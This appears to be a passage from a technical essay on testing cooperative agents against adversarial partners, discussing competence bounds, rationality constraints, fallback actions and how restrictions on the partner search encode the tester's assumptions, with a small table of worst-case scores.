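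The result becomes more useful if the agent has a fallback, such as a row G in which it works alone and the team earns −1 whatever the partner does. With a partner that plays E, the always-A agent still earns −3, but it could lose two fewer points by playing G. Over ten rounds with this partner, an agent that switched to G after seeing E once would lose 12 points instead of 30. An unrestricted search would find the always-A agent's failure to switch, but a search with a competence bound of 0.8 would miss it.

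Adding G also stops the rationality constraint from excluding any partner. Every column earns −1 with a teammate who always plays G, so every column, including E, is a best response to that teammate. The search for the most damaging rational partner therefore selects the saboteur. An idle teammate in a kitchen creates the same problem, and here it occurs in the kind of game where the agent could protect itself. A developer who adds a safe fallback to an agent should therefore check that the constraint still excludes the partners it was meant to exclude.

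### The restriction builds in the tester's assumptions

Every restriction requires someone to decide in advance which partners count as credible. Wang and colleagues must choose a value for the competence bound or its weight. GOAT can search only among partners that resemble its training data. The rationality constraint has no threshold to set, but it assumes that the partner shares the team's reward, and it rejects any partner that falls even slightly short of the best choice. If that assumption is wrong, the search will never reveal the error, because it excludes the partners that would expose it.

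The behaviour a restriction is meant to prevent can be hard to define. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) compares how often several training methods produce sabotage. Its researchers found self-sabotage difficult to define in complex tasks, so they added a boundary to a simple movement task and counted the episodes that ended early. By this count, their method, XPM-Sim, produced less sabotage than CoMeDi. Lauffer and colleagues similarly added a penalty square to their coin game. These tests work because they include one action that no helpful agent would take. A real kitchen has no such marker, so it can be unclear whether a cook standing by the plates is obstructing the team or waiting for a pot.

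However, dropping the restriction doesn't remove the problem. An unrestricted search also assumes something about the partner: that it wants the team to fail and will accept any loss to make that happen. For most teammates, this is less plausible than the assumptions it replaces.

He and colleagues handle the problem of thresholds better by reporting the robot's failures at every level of naturalness. Earlier work on robot control either prepared for any movement a person could physically make or considered only movements that a model of people rated as likely enough.

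A developer can treat competence in the same way. The next table gives the lowest score a partner can inflict in the four-column game at several competence bounds, both on the original agent and on one that plays A and B equally often. Partners may mix columns.

| Competence bound | Always plays A | Plays A and B equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
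| −3 (no restriction) | −3 | −3 |

The agent that mixes does better at every bound except when there is no restriction, where the two agents do equally well. So two developers who disagree about the right bound can agree about which agent is more robust to competent partners. If the two columns had crossed, the developers could have seen from the table at which bound the ranking changed. A reader who thinks 0.8 is too strict can look up the score at 0.5.

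A tester who reports the whole range still has to choose the scale. With the people in the example, the agent that always plays A averages 0.74 and the agent that mixes averages 0.40, the reverse of their order in the table. Competence doesn't measure how common a partner is, and no choice of bound would have revealed this reversal. The developer has to decide whether to test how the agent copes with any competent stranger or with the people who will use it.
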